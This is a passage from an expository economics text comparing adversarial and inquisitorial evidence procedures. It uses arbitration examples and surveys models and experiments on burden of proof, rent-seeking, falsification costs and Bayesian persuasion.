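|---|---|---|
| Same as the arbitrator's | The correct award | 50 |
| Same as the arbitrator's | $5,000 more than the correct award | 50 |
| $10,000 higher | The correct award | 125 |
| $10,000 higher | $5,000 more than the correct award | 175 |
| $10,000 higher | $5,000 less than the correct award | 75 |

Che and Kartik call the adviser in the fourth row a zealot because he thinks the evidence will support what he already wants. They call the adviser in the last row a skeptic.

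If the arbitrator let a hard-working expert set the award, the expert would lose his reason for working hard. Without a test, a toxicologist whose estimate was $10,000 higher would award what he thought was right, with an expected squared error of 100. A test would reduce the error to 50, so it would be worth 50 to him instead of 125. He would no longer have to persuade anyone, and nobody would hold his silence against him.

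### An experiment with conflicting tasks

In *Conflicting tasks and moral hazard*, Hoppe and Kusterer (2011) tested whether a single agent is reluctant to do two jobs that work against each other. Their 474 subjects played merchants and sales representatives. A merchant wanted to sell two products and could tie the representative's pay to which products sold, but not to effort. Wages could not be negative.

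Hoppe and Kusterer compared four treatments. In two, the products competed, so promoting one made the other less likely to sell, much as evidence for the maker cancels evidence for the claimant. In the other two, promoting one product had no effect on the other. In each pair of treatments, some merchants had one representative for both products and others had a separate representative for each. Hoppe and Kusterer chose the numbers so that, in theory, a merchant with competing products and one representative would pay for only one effort, while every other merchant would pay for two.

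Representatives who had to promote both competing products chose two efforts significantly less often than those in the other three treatments. This supports the reasoning behind Dewatripont and Tirole's result, although the subjects promoted products rather than searching for evidence, and no judge made a decision.

The problem was less severe than the theory predicts. A substantial share of representatives with competing products still made both efforts, mostly when the merchant made a very generous offer. Kusterer's dissertation suggests that fairness and reciprocity explain this, since a person who receives a good offer may feel obliged to return the favour.

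The merchants' profits also departed from the prediction when the products competed. Merchants earned slightly more on average with one representative than with two, because single representatives worked harder than expected and merchants with two representatives offered more total pay than merchants with one. For an arbitrator, this suggests that one well-paid expert might do better than the prize formula implies, at least if he regards the pay as generous. When the products did not compete, merchants earned significantly more with one representative, as the theory predicts, because the rent that motivates him to promote one product also motivates him to promote the other.

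## Party-led and judge-led inquiry compared for accuracy

Dewatripont and Tirole compared what advocates and a neutral agent must be paid for the same searches, while other economists have compared how often each procedure leads to the right verdict. The best-known result in favour of the parties is in Shin's *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration* (1998), which found that an arbitrator who investigates for herself does strictly worse than one who hears the parties, even if her own information is on average as good as theirs. The advantage comes from the burden of proof, which lets the arbitrator who hears the parties learn something even when neither side proves its case.

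### What silence reveals about the better-informed side

In a simplified version of Shin's comparison, the claim is as likely to be true as false, and a search produces either conclusive proof of the truth or nothing. The maker, who has the production records, finds proof 90 per cent of the time, while the claimant finds it 30 per cent of the time. An arbitrator who investigates alone finds it 60 per cent of the time, the average of the two.

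Alone, she finds proof in 600 of 1,000 disputes. In the other 400 she can only guess, so she gets 200 wrong.

If she hears the parties instead, each side hides proof that would hurt it. In the 500 disputes where the claim is true, the claimant proves it in 150 and both sides are silent in 350. In the 500 where it is false, the maker proves that in 450 and both sides are silent in 50. Once again 400 disputes end without proof, but this time the claim is true in 350 of them. If she puts the burden of proof on the maker, finding for the claimant whenever both sides are silent, she makes only 50 mistakes.

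The maker's silence is seven times as likely when the claim is true as when it is false, because the maker would usually have had evidence against a false claim. Silence is therefore almost as informative as a positive result on the laboratory test described earlier, which had a likelihood ratio of 8.

The burden of proof has to fall on the better-informed side. If the arbitrator rejected the claim after silence, she would make 350 mistakes, many more than she would make alone. If she could pick out the better-informed side three times in four, she would be right in 87.5 per cent of disputes, compared with 80 per cent alone. If she picked at random, she would do no better than alone.

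The claimant wins unless the maker proves him wrong, so the claimant's own evidence never changes the verdict here. Hearing only the maker would work equally well. The arbitrator benefits from reading a well-informed party's silence skeptically, as in the unraveling argument. She needs to hear both sides if the better-informed party is sometimes the claimant and sometimes the maker.

If both sides found proof 60 per cent of the time, the arbitrator would learn nothing from silence, and the two procedures would be equally accurate in this simplified version. Shin (1996), in a draft of the same paper, attributed the parties' advantage to increasing marginal returns to a party's information, which the arbitrator's information does not have. The table below illustrates this with a claimant who finds proof 60 per cent of the time and an arbitrator who, investigating alone, is again as well informed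 as the average of the two parties.

| Maker's chance of finding proof | Correct verdicts, hearing the parties | Correct verdicts, arbitrator alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 65% |
| 30% | 80% | 72.5% |
| 60% | 80% | 80% |
| 80% | 90% | 85% |
| 100% | 100% | 90% |

Under party-led inquiry, giving the decision-maker better information doesn't improve accuracy until he knows more than the claimant. After that, each 10-point improvement in his information adds 5 points of accuracy. Under arbitrator-led inquiry, accuracy rises at that same rate throughout.

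It follows that a court would make more mistakes if it took information from the stronger side and gave an equal amount to the weaker one. When the two sides' chances of finding proof are 90 and 30 per cent, the arbitrator is right 95 per cent of the time, and when both are 60 per cent, she is right 80 per cent of the time. Under the better rule, all the mistakes fall on makers whose product was harmless but who found no proof of it.

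### One search or two

Whether the parties are more accurate than a neutral investigator depends on how much searching the investigator does. Shin gives the arbitrator the average of the two parties' information. Iossa and Palumbo instead give their investigator two independent searches, as many as the parties make between them, to avoid favouring the parties merely because there are two of them.

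If each search succeeds 60 per cent of the time, an investigator who searches twice finds nothing in 160 disputes out of 1,000. When the parties search instead, the side that needs the proof lacks it in 400, because the other side hides any proof it finds. Iossa and Palumbo conclude that an impartial investigator is always better if nobody can appeal against the decision.

The same change reverses the ranking in the example with the well-informed maker. The arbitrator with one search makes 200 mistakes and the parties cause 50. If an investigator made both the 90 per cent search and the 30 per cent search, both would fail in 70 disputes, and he would guess wrong in 35 of them. A truthful investigator who knows everything the parties know can never do worse than they do, because he reports whatever either of them would have shown. Placing the burden of proof well recovers most, but not all,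 of the accuracy lost to hidden evidence.

The choice between one search and two therefore depends on effort. If a public investigator works as hard as two opposed consultants combined, Iossa and Palumbo's comparison is the fair one. Kim's (2014) *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures with Information Acquisition* models effort instead of assuming it, for disputes with a yes-or-no verdict.

Kim found two advantages for the adversarial system. Advocates search harder than a judge who investigates for herself, and the judge can infer something from their silence. The system's weakness is that the judge depends on what the advocates choose to pass on. Where this problem is serious enough, the inquisitorial system is more accurate even though the judge has less incentive to search.

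The earlier numbers show roughly how much harder the advocates must work. A judge who makes two searches, each with a 40 per cent chance of success, fails to find proof 36 per cent of the time. To match her, the better-informed advocate must find proof 64 per cent of the time. Decision-based rewards might motivate him to do so, but he has a large gap to close.

In a later paper, Kim adapted the same model and found that when litigants supply the testimony, their behaviour can increase the judge's uncertainty and make decisions less accurate than under a centralized arrangement.

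### When the arbitrator may be biased

Shin's arbitrator wants to reach the right verdict. Iossa and Palumbo also consider a decision-maker who may gain privately from the wrong one, because of corruption or political views, for example. The government or legislature that appointed her cannot tell whether she is biased. When there is no hard evidence, it can either allow her discretion or require a noncommittal verdict.

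Discretion lets the decision-maker act on the impression she forms at the hearing. In the model, this impression reveals the truth, so an honest decision-maker with discretion always gets the verdict right. A biased one may abuse that discretion. When a wrong verdict is three times as bad as a noncommittal one and there are no appeals, discretion is better only if fewer than a third of decision-makers are biased.

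Appeals change who should supply the evidence. Suppose each side's search succeeds 60 per cent of the time, and neither side shows anything. A claimant whose own search failed can work out that there is a 43 per cent chance the maker is hiding proof of the claim. If a truthful investigator had reported finding nothing, there would be no hidden proof. A claimant who loses after the maker stays silent therefore has more reason to pay for an appeal, which might uncover that proof and expose a biased arbitrator.

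The claimant knows that any evidence the maker hides must help the claim, but he cannot tell which side an investigator's hidden evidence would favour. So even an investigator who sometimes hides evidence would not give the losing side the same incentive.

Iossa and Palumbo pair discretion with evidence from the parties, and strict rules with evidence from an investigator. The published version, *Information Provision and Monitoring of the Decision Maker*, also finds that evidence from the parties leads to better monitoring through appeals and less opportunism by the decision-maker. Iossa and Palumbo observe that civil-law systems, which use impartial investigators, also rely more on predetermined standards than common-law systems do. This fits the model, but it is weak evidence that the pairing works better, because countries that inherited the same legal tradition would share both features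 anyway.

Palumbo (2000), in *Decision Rules and Optimal Delegation of Information Acquisition*, had already argued for the same two pairings, parties with a discretionary judge and a neutral agent with a restrictive rule. The first does better when a search is likely to succeed, because hiding evidence then causes little harm. The second does better when success is unlikely.

Hiding proof matters only if the other side has not found it too. When each side's search succeeds 90 per cent of the time, the side that needs the proof lacks it in 9 per cent of the disputes in which at least one side finds it. When each search succeeds 10 per cent of the time, the figure is 47 per cent.

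### Combining extreme estimates or averaging them all

In these examples, a search finds either proof or nothing. Often, though, the evidence is a set of conflicting estimates that the arbitrator has to combine. Kobayashi and Froeb (2000), in *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes*, compared two ways of doing this. In the adversarial regime, the court's estimate rests on the difference between the most favourable items each side produces. In the inquisitorial regime, it is the average of the whole sample. They found that neither regime dominates the other, as the parties have better information but an ideal investigator is neutral.

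Suppose the claimant's true harm is $45,000, and ten laboratories each estimate it. The claimant presents the highest estimate and the maker the lowest. The arbitrator awards the midpoint, while an investigator would average all ten.

If each of the ten laboratories is equally likely to miss by any amount up to $10,000 in either direction, the midpoint between the highest and lowest estimates is typically off by about $1,230 and the average by about $1,830 (measured as the square root of the average squared error). The midpoint does well because no laboratory can miss by more than $10,000. The highest estimate is usually near the top of the possible range and the lowest near the bottom, and the truth lies halfway between those limits.

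If the errors instead follow a bell curve with the same overall spread, the average is still off by about $1,830, but the midpoint is off by about $2,490. Errors on a bell curve have no maximum size, so a single extreme estimate can shift the midpoint a long way, while it affects the average less.

The table gives variances, which measure average squared error. The first two rows assume errors spread evenly over a range of length 1, and the last two assume bell-curve errors with variance 1 for a single estimate.

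| Shape of the errors | Number of estimates | Variance of the midpoint | Variance of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even, between fixed limits | 10 | 0.0038 | 0.0083 |
| Even, between fixed limits | 100 | 0.00005 | 0.0008 |
| Bell curve | 10 | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| Bell curve | 100 | 0.09 | 0.01 |

For n estimates spread evenly over an interval of length 1, the midpoint of the highest and lowest has variance 1/(2(n + 1)(n + 2)), and the average has variance 1/(12n). With ten estimates, these are 1/264 and 1/120. Adding estimates increases the relative advantage of whichever method is already more accurate. An arbitrator who relies on the two extremes therefore needs some reason to think that errors have limits, which few toxicologists could guarantee.

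The midpoint is a simplified stand-in for Kobayashi and Froeb's estimator. The two carry the same information if each side's best item counts by how far it favors that side, measured from a neutral figure. If the claimant's best estimate is $8,000 above that figure and the maker's is $5,000 below, the estimator is the difference, $3,000, and the midpoint lies $1,500 above the neutral figure. The difference is always twice the midpoint's distance from that figure. Kobayashi and Froeb's estimators are also costly to produce, whereas in the example both sides see the same ten estimates at no cost.

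The midpoint has another weakness if the sides commission separate laboratories and one can afford more of them. Suppose the claimant hires ten and the maker five, with errors spread evenly up to $10,000 in either direction. On average, the claimant's highest estimate will be more extreme than the maker's lowest, and the midpoint will be about $760 too high. If the errors follow the bell curve instead, it will be about $1,080 too high. An arbitrator who knows how many laboratories each side hired can correct for this, but neither side has to tell her about laboratories whose results it doesn't use.

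Froeb, Ganglmair and Tschantz (2016), in *Adversarial Decision Making*, found a bias that arises even when both sides start from the same evidence. Each side builds a model to explain the evidence, and the court tries to choose the more likely model but does so imperfectly. A more extreme model is less likely to be chosen but gives its side a better outcome if it is.

For example, suppose the maker's model implies an award of $30,000. If the claimant's consultant offers a model that implies $50,000, and the court accepts it over the maker's 60 per cent of the time, the claimant gets $42,000 on average. If the consultant offers a $70,000 model that the court accepts only 40 per cent of the time, the claimant averages $46,000, so he does better with the model that is less likely to be accepted. A court that could tell the models apart more reliably might accept the $70,000 model only 20 per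 cent of the time. The claimant would then average $38,000 with it and do better with the $50,000 model.

Froeb and colleagues found that the equilibrium bias favours the side with the less likely and more extreme interpretation. The bias disappears as the court gets better at telling the models apart or as the amount of evidence grows. It is therefore worst when there is little evidence and the judge has little expertise, as in many disputes where a judge wants help.

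### Experiments that compare the procedures

The earliest experiments concerned how people hear evidence. In *Adversary Presentation and Bias in Legal Decisionmaking* (1972), Thibaut, Walker and Lind tested the legal philosopher Lon Fuller's claim that adversarial presentation protects decision-makers from their own first impressions. Two people presented the facts in the adversarial version, and one person did in the inquisitorial version. As Fuller had claimed, decision-makers' existing biases affected their verdicts less when there were two presenters. The experiment supports having two people present the facts, but it does not show that two sides find more evidence than one investigator.

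In *Discovery and Presentation of Evidence in Adversary and Nonadversary Proceedings* (1973), the same researchers, Lind, Thibaut and Walker, suspected that how people search for information, and what they pass on, depends on how the facts divide between the two sides. They therefore controlled how much favourable information their subjects received.

A later experiment found that which procedure is more accurate can depend on how information is divided between the parties. Block, Parker, Vyborna and Dusek (2000) had a referee decide a dispute between two parties. In the adversarial version, the referee stayed passive until the decision, and the parties controlled which facts came out. In the inquisitorial version, the referee controlled the inquiry, and the parties were only witnesses with an interest in the result. One party, "Mr. Wrong", deserved to lose and held information that would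 discredit him.

When only Mr. Wrong knew about that information, the inquisitorial procedure revealed more and led to more accurate decisions. When his opponent, "Mr. Right", had a clue about its contents, the adversarial procedure did better on both measures. This fits the models of opposed parties, in which an opponent helps only if he has evidence of his own or can refute the other side. Without a clue, Mr. Right knew no more than the referee about what to look for.

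Block and Parker (2000), in *Some Experimental Evidence on Decision Making*, used data from this experiment to test Shin's reasoning about disputes in which the decisive facts never came out. In such disputes, Shin's arbitrator would infer something from the better-informed side's failure to prove its case. The decision-makers in the experiment did not, and those in the adversarial version were more inclined to split the stake equally than those in the inquisitorial version. In Block and Parker's 2004 analysis, the inquisitorial decisions were also more accurate when the facts stayed hidden.

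Splitting the stake would eliminate the parties' advantage in the example with the well-informed maker. If the arbitrator awarded half the damages in all 400 silent disputes, she would misdirect as much money as in 200 completely wrong verdicts, which equals her loss when she investigates alone. Jin and colleagues also found too little skepticism about silence, so Shin's advantage probably depends on a formal rule about who bears the burden of proof. A court can set such a rule in advance, so the judge doesn't have to work out the inference herself.

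*Nothing But the Truth* (Boudreau and McCubbins, 2008) studies experts who are free to lie. The researchers recruited 324 students and gave them mathematics problems from the SAT, an American university admissions test, each with two possible answers. Participants earned 50 cents for a right answer and lost 50 cents for a wrong one. A control group worked alone.

In the other groups, the experimenters chose two participants as experts for each problem and showed them the correct answer. One expert earned 50 cents for every participant who answered correctly, and the other earned 50 cents for every participant who answered wrongly. Everyone knew about this arrangement, but the other participants did not know which expert was which. Each expert then recommended an answer. In theory, these recommendations are cheap talk, and participants should ignore them.

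Competition alone tended not to improve decisions relative to the control group, but participants benefited when both experts told the truth. They seem to have assumed that two opposed experts who agree must be right, which worked because the two rarely gave the same false answer.

A $15 fine for each lie raised the chance that an expert told the truth by 44 per cent and the participants' chance of a correct answer by 56 per cent. Fines of $5 and $1 did not differ significantly from the $15 fine in their effect on truth-telling. The result for the $1 fine is surprising, because an expert who misled a typical group of 11 participants would have earned $5.50. Checking the experts' statements without fining liars did not make the experts more truthful, but participants still answered better because the experimenters replaced the false statements they caught.

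In another version, the experts could give reasons and respond to each other up to three times. The expert who gained from wrong answers always lied and the other always told the truth, so participants always saw a disagreement. These participants did better than both the control group and those who heard competing experts without reasons. Participants can sometimes check a reason given for a mathematics answer within the 60 seconds allowed. An arbitrator who hears two toxicologists disagree about a dose estimate usually can't check their reasons, so the benefit may be smaller in disputes like this.

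In *Competition in the Courtroom* (2009), Boudreau and McCubbins found that competing testimony alone does not make unsophisticated participants decide like sophisticated ones. None of their groups heard a neutral expert, so the results show when competing experts are better than no expert, but not whether one honest adviser would have been better than both.

Research on mock juries gives a further reason for doubt. *Expert Evidence*, a research summary on the psychologist Margaret Kovera's website, describes a study by Levett and Kovera in which jurors who read a trial transcript with an opposing expert became more skeptical of all expert testimony, but no better at recognising flawed research. They also returned more guilty verdicts, whether or not the opposing expert had addressed the first expert's methods. Cross-examination did not seem to make jurors better at spotting flaws either.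 If arbitrators react in the same way, a maker with a weak case could gain by hiring an expert merely to disagree, because the claimant's sound evidence would lose credibility along with his own.

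## What contests over evidence cost: spending and falsification

Tullock objected to both the accuracy of adversarial trials and the money "put in by someone who is attempting to mislead" (quoted in Club Troppo's 2008 blog post *Common law versus civil law*). At least one side in a dispute over facts is usually wrong, and what it spends cancels part of what the other side spends. Economists call this rent-seeking, which means spending money to win a larger share of a fixed sum without adding to it.

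### The simplest contest

Parisi (2002), in *Rent-Seeking Through Litigation*, modelled a trial as a contest in which each side's expected share of the award equals its share of the total spending. Suppose $90,000 is at stake, the claimant spends C and the maker spends M. The claimant expects to end up with

90,000 × C/(C + M) − C.

One more dollar of spending raises his expected award by 90,000 × M/(C + M)², and he keeps spending until that gain falls to one dollar. The maker likewise spends until one more dollar lowers the expected award by only one dollar, so in equilibrium both spend the same amount, E. Then 90,000 × E/(2E)² = 1, which gives E = $22,500.

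Each side therefore spends a quarter of the stake, so together they spend half. They get equal shares, as they would if both spent the same small amount. Agreeing to spend $1,000 each would save them $43,000 together, but the agreement would not last, because a claimant who broke it and spent about $8,500 could expect nearly 90 per cent of the award.

Total spending rises with the number of people competing for the same money. N rivals for a fixed sum together spend (N − 1)/N of it, so three people who each claim all of a $90,000 fund spend $60,000 in total, and ten spend $81,000. But joint claimants who share one award may spend less by leaving the work to each other. The price of evidence does not affect the total. If consultants doubled their fees, each side would buy half as many hours and spend the same amount.

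In this contest, a dollar spent on a false claim persuades the arbitrator as much as a dollar spent on a true one, so the arbitrator learns nothing from the spending. Parisi acknowledged that even when the parties' spending cancels out, it may still benefit society if it helps the court decide correctly, and that each side also exposes flaws in the other's evidence.

Now suppose a dollar spent supporting the truth has the same effect as several dollars spent against it, and the loser gets nothing. The two sides still spend equal amounts, but less than before, and the side that is right wins more often. The last column adds both sides' spending to the expected loss from error ($90,000 times the chance of a wrong verdict).

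| Dollars needed to offset one dollar spent on the truth | Each side spends | Correct verdicts | Spending plus expected error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $22,500 | 50% | $90,000 |
| 2 | $20,000 | 67% | $70,000 |
| 4 | $14,400 | 80% | $46,800 |
| 9 | $8,100 | 90% | $25,200 |

A coin toss would cost nothing and leave an expected error of $45,000. The contest does better only if the truth has an advantage of more than about 4.2 to 1. In every row, the side that is wrong spends half the money, as Tullock complained. Whether the money is wasted depends on how much easier it is to argue for the truth, which the model does not determine.

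### How much weight to give the judge's own findings

Parisi treated the choice between the two procedures as a matter of degree. In his model, the award is a weighted average of what the judge's own inquiry supports and what the parties' contest produces. If the judge's findings get a weight of w, only the remaining 1 − w of the stake depends on the contest, and each side spends (1 − w)/4 of the stake. With equal weights, the claimant and the maker each spend $11,250 instead of $22,500.

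The best weight for an arbitrator to give her own findings is the one that maximizes the benefit of accurate decisions minus what she and the parties spend. Suppose $100,000 is at stake and evidence costs $1,000 a unit. Under Posner's formula for the chance of error, the best amount of evidence is nine units, but the parties would together buy 50 in a pure contest. If the arbitrator gives her own findings a weight of 82 per cent, the parties together buy the best amount, for $9,000. The next table changes one feature of this case at a time and leaves out what the arbitrator's own inquiry costs and reveals.

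| Case | Best total spending by the parties | What they spend in a pure contest | Weight on the arbitrator's findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 at stake, two parties | $9,000 | $50,000 | 82% |
| $1 million at stake | $30,600 | $500,000 | 94% |
| Four rivals for $100,000 | $9,000 | $75,000 | 88% |
| $100,000 at stake, but the ruling also settles nine similar disputes | $30,600 | $50,000 | 39% |
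| Evidence costs $4,000 a unit | $16,000 | $50,000 | 68% |

The second, third and fourth rows agree with Parisi's conclusions. He found that judges should rely more on their own findings when more money depends on the parties' evidence or when more rivals compete for that money. He also found that judges should usually rely more on the parties when a case matters to many other people. This last result assumes that a case's importance adds about equally to the value of the parties' evidence and the value of the judge's findings.

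In the example's row on expensive evidence, higher private costs call for less weight on the judge's findings, because the parties already cut their purchases from 50 units to 12.5 when the price goes up. Parisi concluded that higher costs call for more weight, but his calculation holds the parties' purchases fixed while the price changes.

Judges' own findings deserve more weight when judges are good at finding and assessing evidence, but less when they scrutinise the parties' evidence strictly. Strict scrutiny already discourages the parties from spending and makes the evidence they do produce more useful.

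Parisi found that the best weight is usually between the extremes, and suggested that this might explain why the two legal traditions have moved closer together. Common-law courts have strict rules of evidence that limit what the parties can gain by spending, while civil-law courts leave more to the parties' motions. A judge who takes part early can also save the parties money. American lawyers gather everything that might matter before a single trial, because they may not be able to introduce it later. A Continental judge holds several hearings and can tell the parties which points she still doubts, so they need not pay to prove what she already accepts.

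The model fits criminal cases less well. It implies more party control in criminal cases than in civil ones, because a wrong conviction does so much harm. But Parisi cites the legal scholar Mirjan Damaška, who observed that parties in continental Europe have more control in civil cases.

### Posner's reply

Parisi reports that in his 1988 debate with Tullock, Posner argued that the people who bear the costs and benefits of a case should shape it. Posner added that inquisitorial procedure gives power to judges and enlarges the public sector, and he doubted that this would improve the courts.

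In his 1999 article, Posner conceded that private parties may gather too much or too little evidence from society's point of view, whereas a judge could in principle stop when another piece would cost more than it was worth. Both errors can occur in the example above. The parties buy 50 units when nine would be best, but if a wrong ruling did more than about $2.6 million of harm in total to everyone it affected, even 50 units would be too few. Giving the parties' evidence full weight would not be enough to correct the shortfall.

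Posner's doubt about whether a judge has enough reason to work hard remains, because Parisi's main results assume that she chooses her effort in society's interest. Parisi notes that if she serves herself or misjudges the case, there may be no weight that leads both her and the parties to make the right amount of effort.

Demougin and Deffains (2008), in *The Inquisitorial and the Adversarial Procedure in a Criminal Court Setting*, reached a result closer to Posner's. In their model, any given level of justice costs society less under the adversarial procedure. The inquisitorial procedure may still be better, because it lets the state control all the spending on investigation, while adversarial spending depends mainly on how much money the individuals have. In the contest, for example, if the maker's lawyers are good enough that each of his dollars offsets four of the claimant's, he wins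 80 per cent of the time whether or not his product is to blame.

### Paying to distort the evidence

In a contest model, the arbitrator responds to the parties' spending according to a fixed formula, regardless of why they spend. In Emons and Fluet's model, the arbitrator knows that the parties are paying to distort the evidence and takes this into account.

Suppose the claimant and the maker both know exactly how much harm the product did. The arbitrator knows only that such harm is normally distributed, with a mean of $45,000 and a standard deviation of $10,000. Testifying costs a party $5,000, and consultants charge extra the further they have to depart from the truth. Shifting the figure by $10,000 adds $5,000 to the cost of testifying, and shifting it by $20,000 adds $20,000.

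Under the inquisitorial procedure, the arbitrator decides whom to hear. Emons and Fluet (2007), in *Accuracy versus Falsification Costs*, analyzed the case where she calls only the claimant. He exaggerates by $10,000, the point at which one more dollar of exaggeration costs him a dollar. She knows this, deducts $10,000 and awards the correct amount, so the $5,000 he spends on exaggerating is wasted. He still exaggerates because each extra dollar he claims raises the award by a dollar, and if he told the truth, she would still deduct $10,000.

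If the decision-maker calls both parties and averages their figures, each extra dollar of distortion moves the award by 50 cents. Each party then distorts its figure by $5,000, which costs it $1,250. Including the cost of testifying, hearing both parties costs $12,500 and hearing one costs $10,000. Hearing both would be cheaper if testifying cost less than $2,500 per party.

The arbitrator may be able to reduce this waste. If she hears the parties in turn, there is an equilibrium in which both tell the truth, because the first knows that exaggerating would lead the second to exaggerate too. She could also commit to not reading some reports, which makes exaggeration less rewarding but leads to some wrong awards.

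Under the adversarial procedure, the parties decide whether to testify. If the true harm is within $5,000 of the expected $45,000, neither does, because changing the award would cost them more than they would gain. This happens in 38 per cent of disputes, and the arbitrator then awards $45,000. If the harm is above $50,000, only the claimant testifies, and if it is below $40,000, only the other party does. A claimant whose harm is just over $50,000 barely exaggerates. One whose harm is $57,200 claims $65,000, and no claimant exaggerates by more than $10,000.

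The two parties never both testify, because the arbitrator can work out the harm from one distorted report. If both testified, at least one of them would gain by changing his report or keeping quiet. The proof assumes that when the arbitrator sees an unexpected pair of reports, she believes that as few parties as possible have departed from their usual behaviour.

The table compares the procedures by total expected cost, which includes the parties' spending and the social cost of wrong awards. That social cost rises with the square of the error in the award.

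| Social cost of an award that is $10,000 wrong | Arbitrator hears nobody | Arbitrator calls one party | Parties decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | $2,000 | $10,000 | $4,600 |
| $20,000 | $20,000 | $10,000 | $5,200 |
| $300,000 | $300,000 | $10,000 | $13,800 |

An arbitrator who cares little about mistakes does best to hear no testimony, but under the adversarial procedure she cannot stop the parties from paying to testify. An arbitrator who cares a great deal about mistakes does best to call a party in every dispute, because under the adversarial procedure the award is slightly wrong when neither party testifies.

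In between, letting the parties decide whether to testify serves her well, because they do so only when the truth is far from what she expected. Calling one party costs $10,000 in every dispute. When the parties decide, testimony always costs less than that because they exaggerate less, and if neither testifies, the mistake is at most $5,000. In the middle row, a $5,000 mistake costs society $5,000, so the adversarial procedure is cheaper in every dispute.

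In this example, the adversarial procedure is the cheapest over a wide middle range, whenever a $10,000 mistake costs society between about $4,700 and $175,000. Emons and Fluet proved only sufficient conditions for one procedure to be better, and they could not give a general ranking of the adversarial procedure against hearing both parties. They also point out that an arbitrator who could choose between refusing testimony, requiring it and leaving it to the parties would have the best of both procedures.

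### Two informed parties and a yes-or-no verdict

In Emons and Fluet's model, the arbitrator makes mistakes only when nobody testifies. The award can take any value, so claimants with different amounts of harm make different claims, which lets her correct for any exaggeration. *Competition in costly talk* (Vaccari, 2023) studies a decision-maker who must choose between two options and sometimes makes mistakes even after hearing both sides.

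Suppose the claimant wins $90,000 if he took in at least 100 units of a chemical and nothing otherwise. Both sides know the true dose. Each can report it accurately for free but pays $900 for each unit of misstatement. Low and high doses are equally likely, and the two sides are alike in every other way, so the arbitrator gives their reports equal weight. She finds for the claimant if the average of the two reports is at least 100.

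If the true dose is 150 or more, the maker would have to spend at least $90,000 to bring the average below 100, so both sides tell the truth. Now suppose it is 125. If the claimant tells the truth, the maker can win by reporting slightly less than 75, which costs him $45,000. If the claimant expects this, he will exaggerate. If he reports 175, the maker would have to report less than 25, at a cost of more than $90,000, and would do better to tell the truth. But then the claimant has no reason to exaggerate, and if he tells the truth, the maker would again gain by underreporting.

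The only stable outcome is for each side to be unpredictable, telling the truth half the time. Otherwise, the claimant reports a figure anywhere between 125 and 175, and the maker reports one between 25 and 75. The arbitrator wrongly rejects the claim 37.5 per cent of the time, and the two sides spend an average of $45,000 on misreporting. That is half the stake, as in the simplest contest, but here the amount depends on the true dose. If the true dose were 101, they would spend about $88,000, and the arbitrator would be wrong almost half the time.

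Vaccari showed that no equilibrium in this game has both sides always telling the truth, because if the arbitrator trusted them, one of them would have a reason to lie. In some equilibria the arbitrator always decides correctly, but these depend on strange beliefs. In one, the maker always tells the truth, and the claimant reports 200 whenever the true dose is between 100 and 200. The arbitrator finds for the claimant only if he reports at least 200, which works because a claimant with a dose below 100 would have to spend more than $90,000 to report that much.

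But suppose the true dose is 150 and both the claimant and the maker report 150. That dose entitles the claimant to win, yet the decision-maker must still reject the claim, because otherwise the claimant would never pay to report 200. To justify rejecting it, she has to believe that the dose was probably below 100 and that the maker paid to overstate it, damaging his own case. If she assumed that only one side had departed from its usual behaviour, she would trust the maker's report and find for the claimant, and the equilibrium would no longer hold.

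Vaccari proved that every equilibrium in which the decision-maker always decides correctly fails this test, and also fails if there is even a tiny chance that she misreads a report. The unpredictable equilibrium passes both tests. With three or more informed parties, truthful reporting can be an equilibrium because the others would expose a single liar, but parties on the same side could all gain by agreeing to lie.

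### An experiment with one adviser or two

Albertazzi, Ploner and Vaccari (2024), in *Welfare and competition in expert advice markets*, tested a similar game on 192 students recruited at the University of Trento. In each of 30 rounds, a computer drew a number between −100 and 100, usually close to zero, and a decision-maker guessed whether it was positive or negative. She earned 600 points for a correct guess and 200 for a wrong one. Two senders knew the number. One earned 1,200 points if she guessed positive and 400 if she guessed negative, and the other earned the reverse. Misstating the number cost a sender about 8 points per unit. In one treatment only one sender reported, and in the other both did.

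| | One sender | Two senders |
|---|---|---|
| Correct guesses | 72.2% | 74.0% |
| Truthful reports | 56.5% | 49.2% |
| Points spent on misreporting, per group | 85.9 | 181.6 |

Hearing the second sender did not significantly raise the decision-maker's earnings. A gain of 1.8 percentage points in accuracy is worth about 7 points to her, while the senders spent 96 more points on misreporting. Both senders earned significantly less when they competed, and the three participants' combined earnings were also significantly lower. Albertazzi and colleagues see this as partial support for Tullock.

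The decision-maker guessed correctly 95 per cent of the time when the two reports had the same sign, but only 49 per cent of the time when they conflicted, which is no better than a coin toss. A second report therefore helped her only when it confirmed the first.

The senders were more honest than Vaccari's unpredictable equilibrium predicts. When the truth was against them, they reported the wrong sign in 41 to 46 per cent of cases, compared with a predicted 60, and decision-makers were right about 74 per cent of the time, compared with a predicted 62. The students who played the senders may have disliked lying for reasons other than its cost. Consultants who testify for a living may be less reluctant to lie.

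Both senders in the experiment already knew the answer, so the second had no facts to add and no reason to search for any. The experiment therefore isolates the cost of the contest that Tullock described and leaves out the extra searching that Posner expected competition to produce. Albertazzi and colleagues contrast their result with a 2021 experiment by Sheth, in which senders could stay silent but could not lie. Competition there significantly increased disclosure and left the receivers better off, although some information remained hidden.

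## Advocates who choose what gets investigated

The senders in Albertazzi and colleagues' experiment knew the answer before they spoke, but lawyers often choose which tests to commission and which experts to question without knowing the answer, and they learn the results along with everyone else. The claimant who chose the skewed test described earlier won 200 disputes out of 300 with nobody opposing him. The outcome changes if an opponent can order tests too.

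### The prosecutor's best investigation

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) illustrates the one-party case with a criminal trial. A judge thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the defendant is guilty, and she will convict if she comes to think the chance is at least 50 per cent. The prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. He chooses what investigation to run, and the law requires him to report its full result.

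If he investigates nothing, the judge acquits everyone. If his investigation always reveals the truth, she convicts only the 30 per cent of defendants who are guilty. The investigation that gets him the most convictions is skewed in the same way as the claimant's test. Out of 1,000 defendants, it implicates all 300 who are guilty and 300 of the 700 who are innocent. Half of those it implicates are guilty, so the judge convicts all 600, although she knows that 70 per cent of defendants are innocent.

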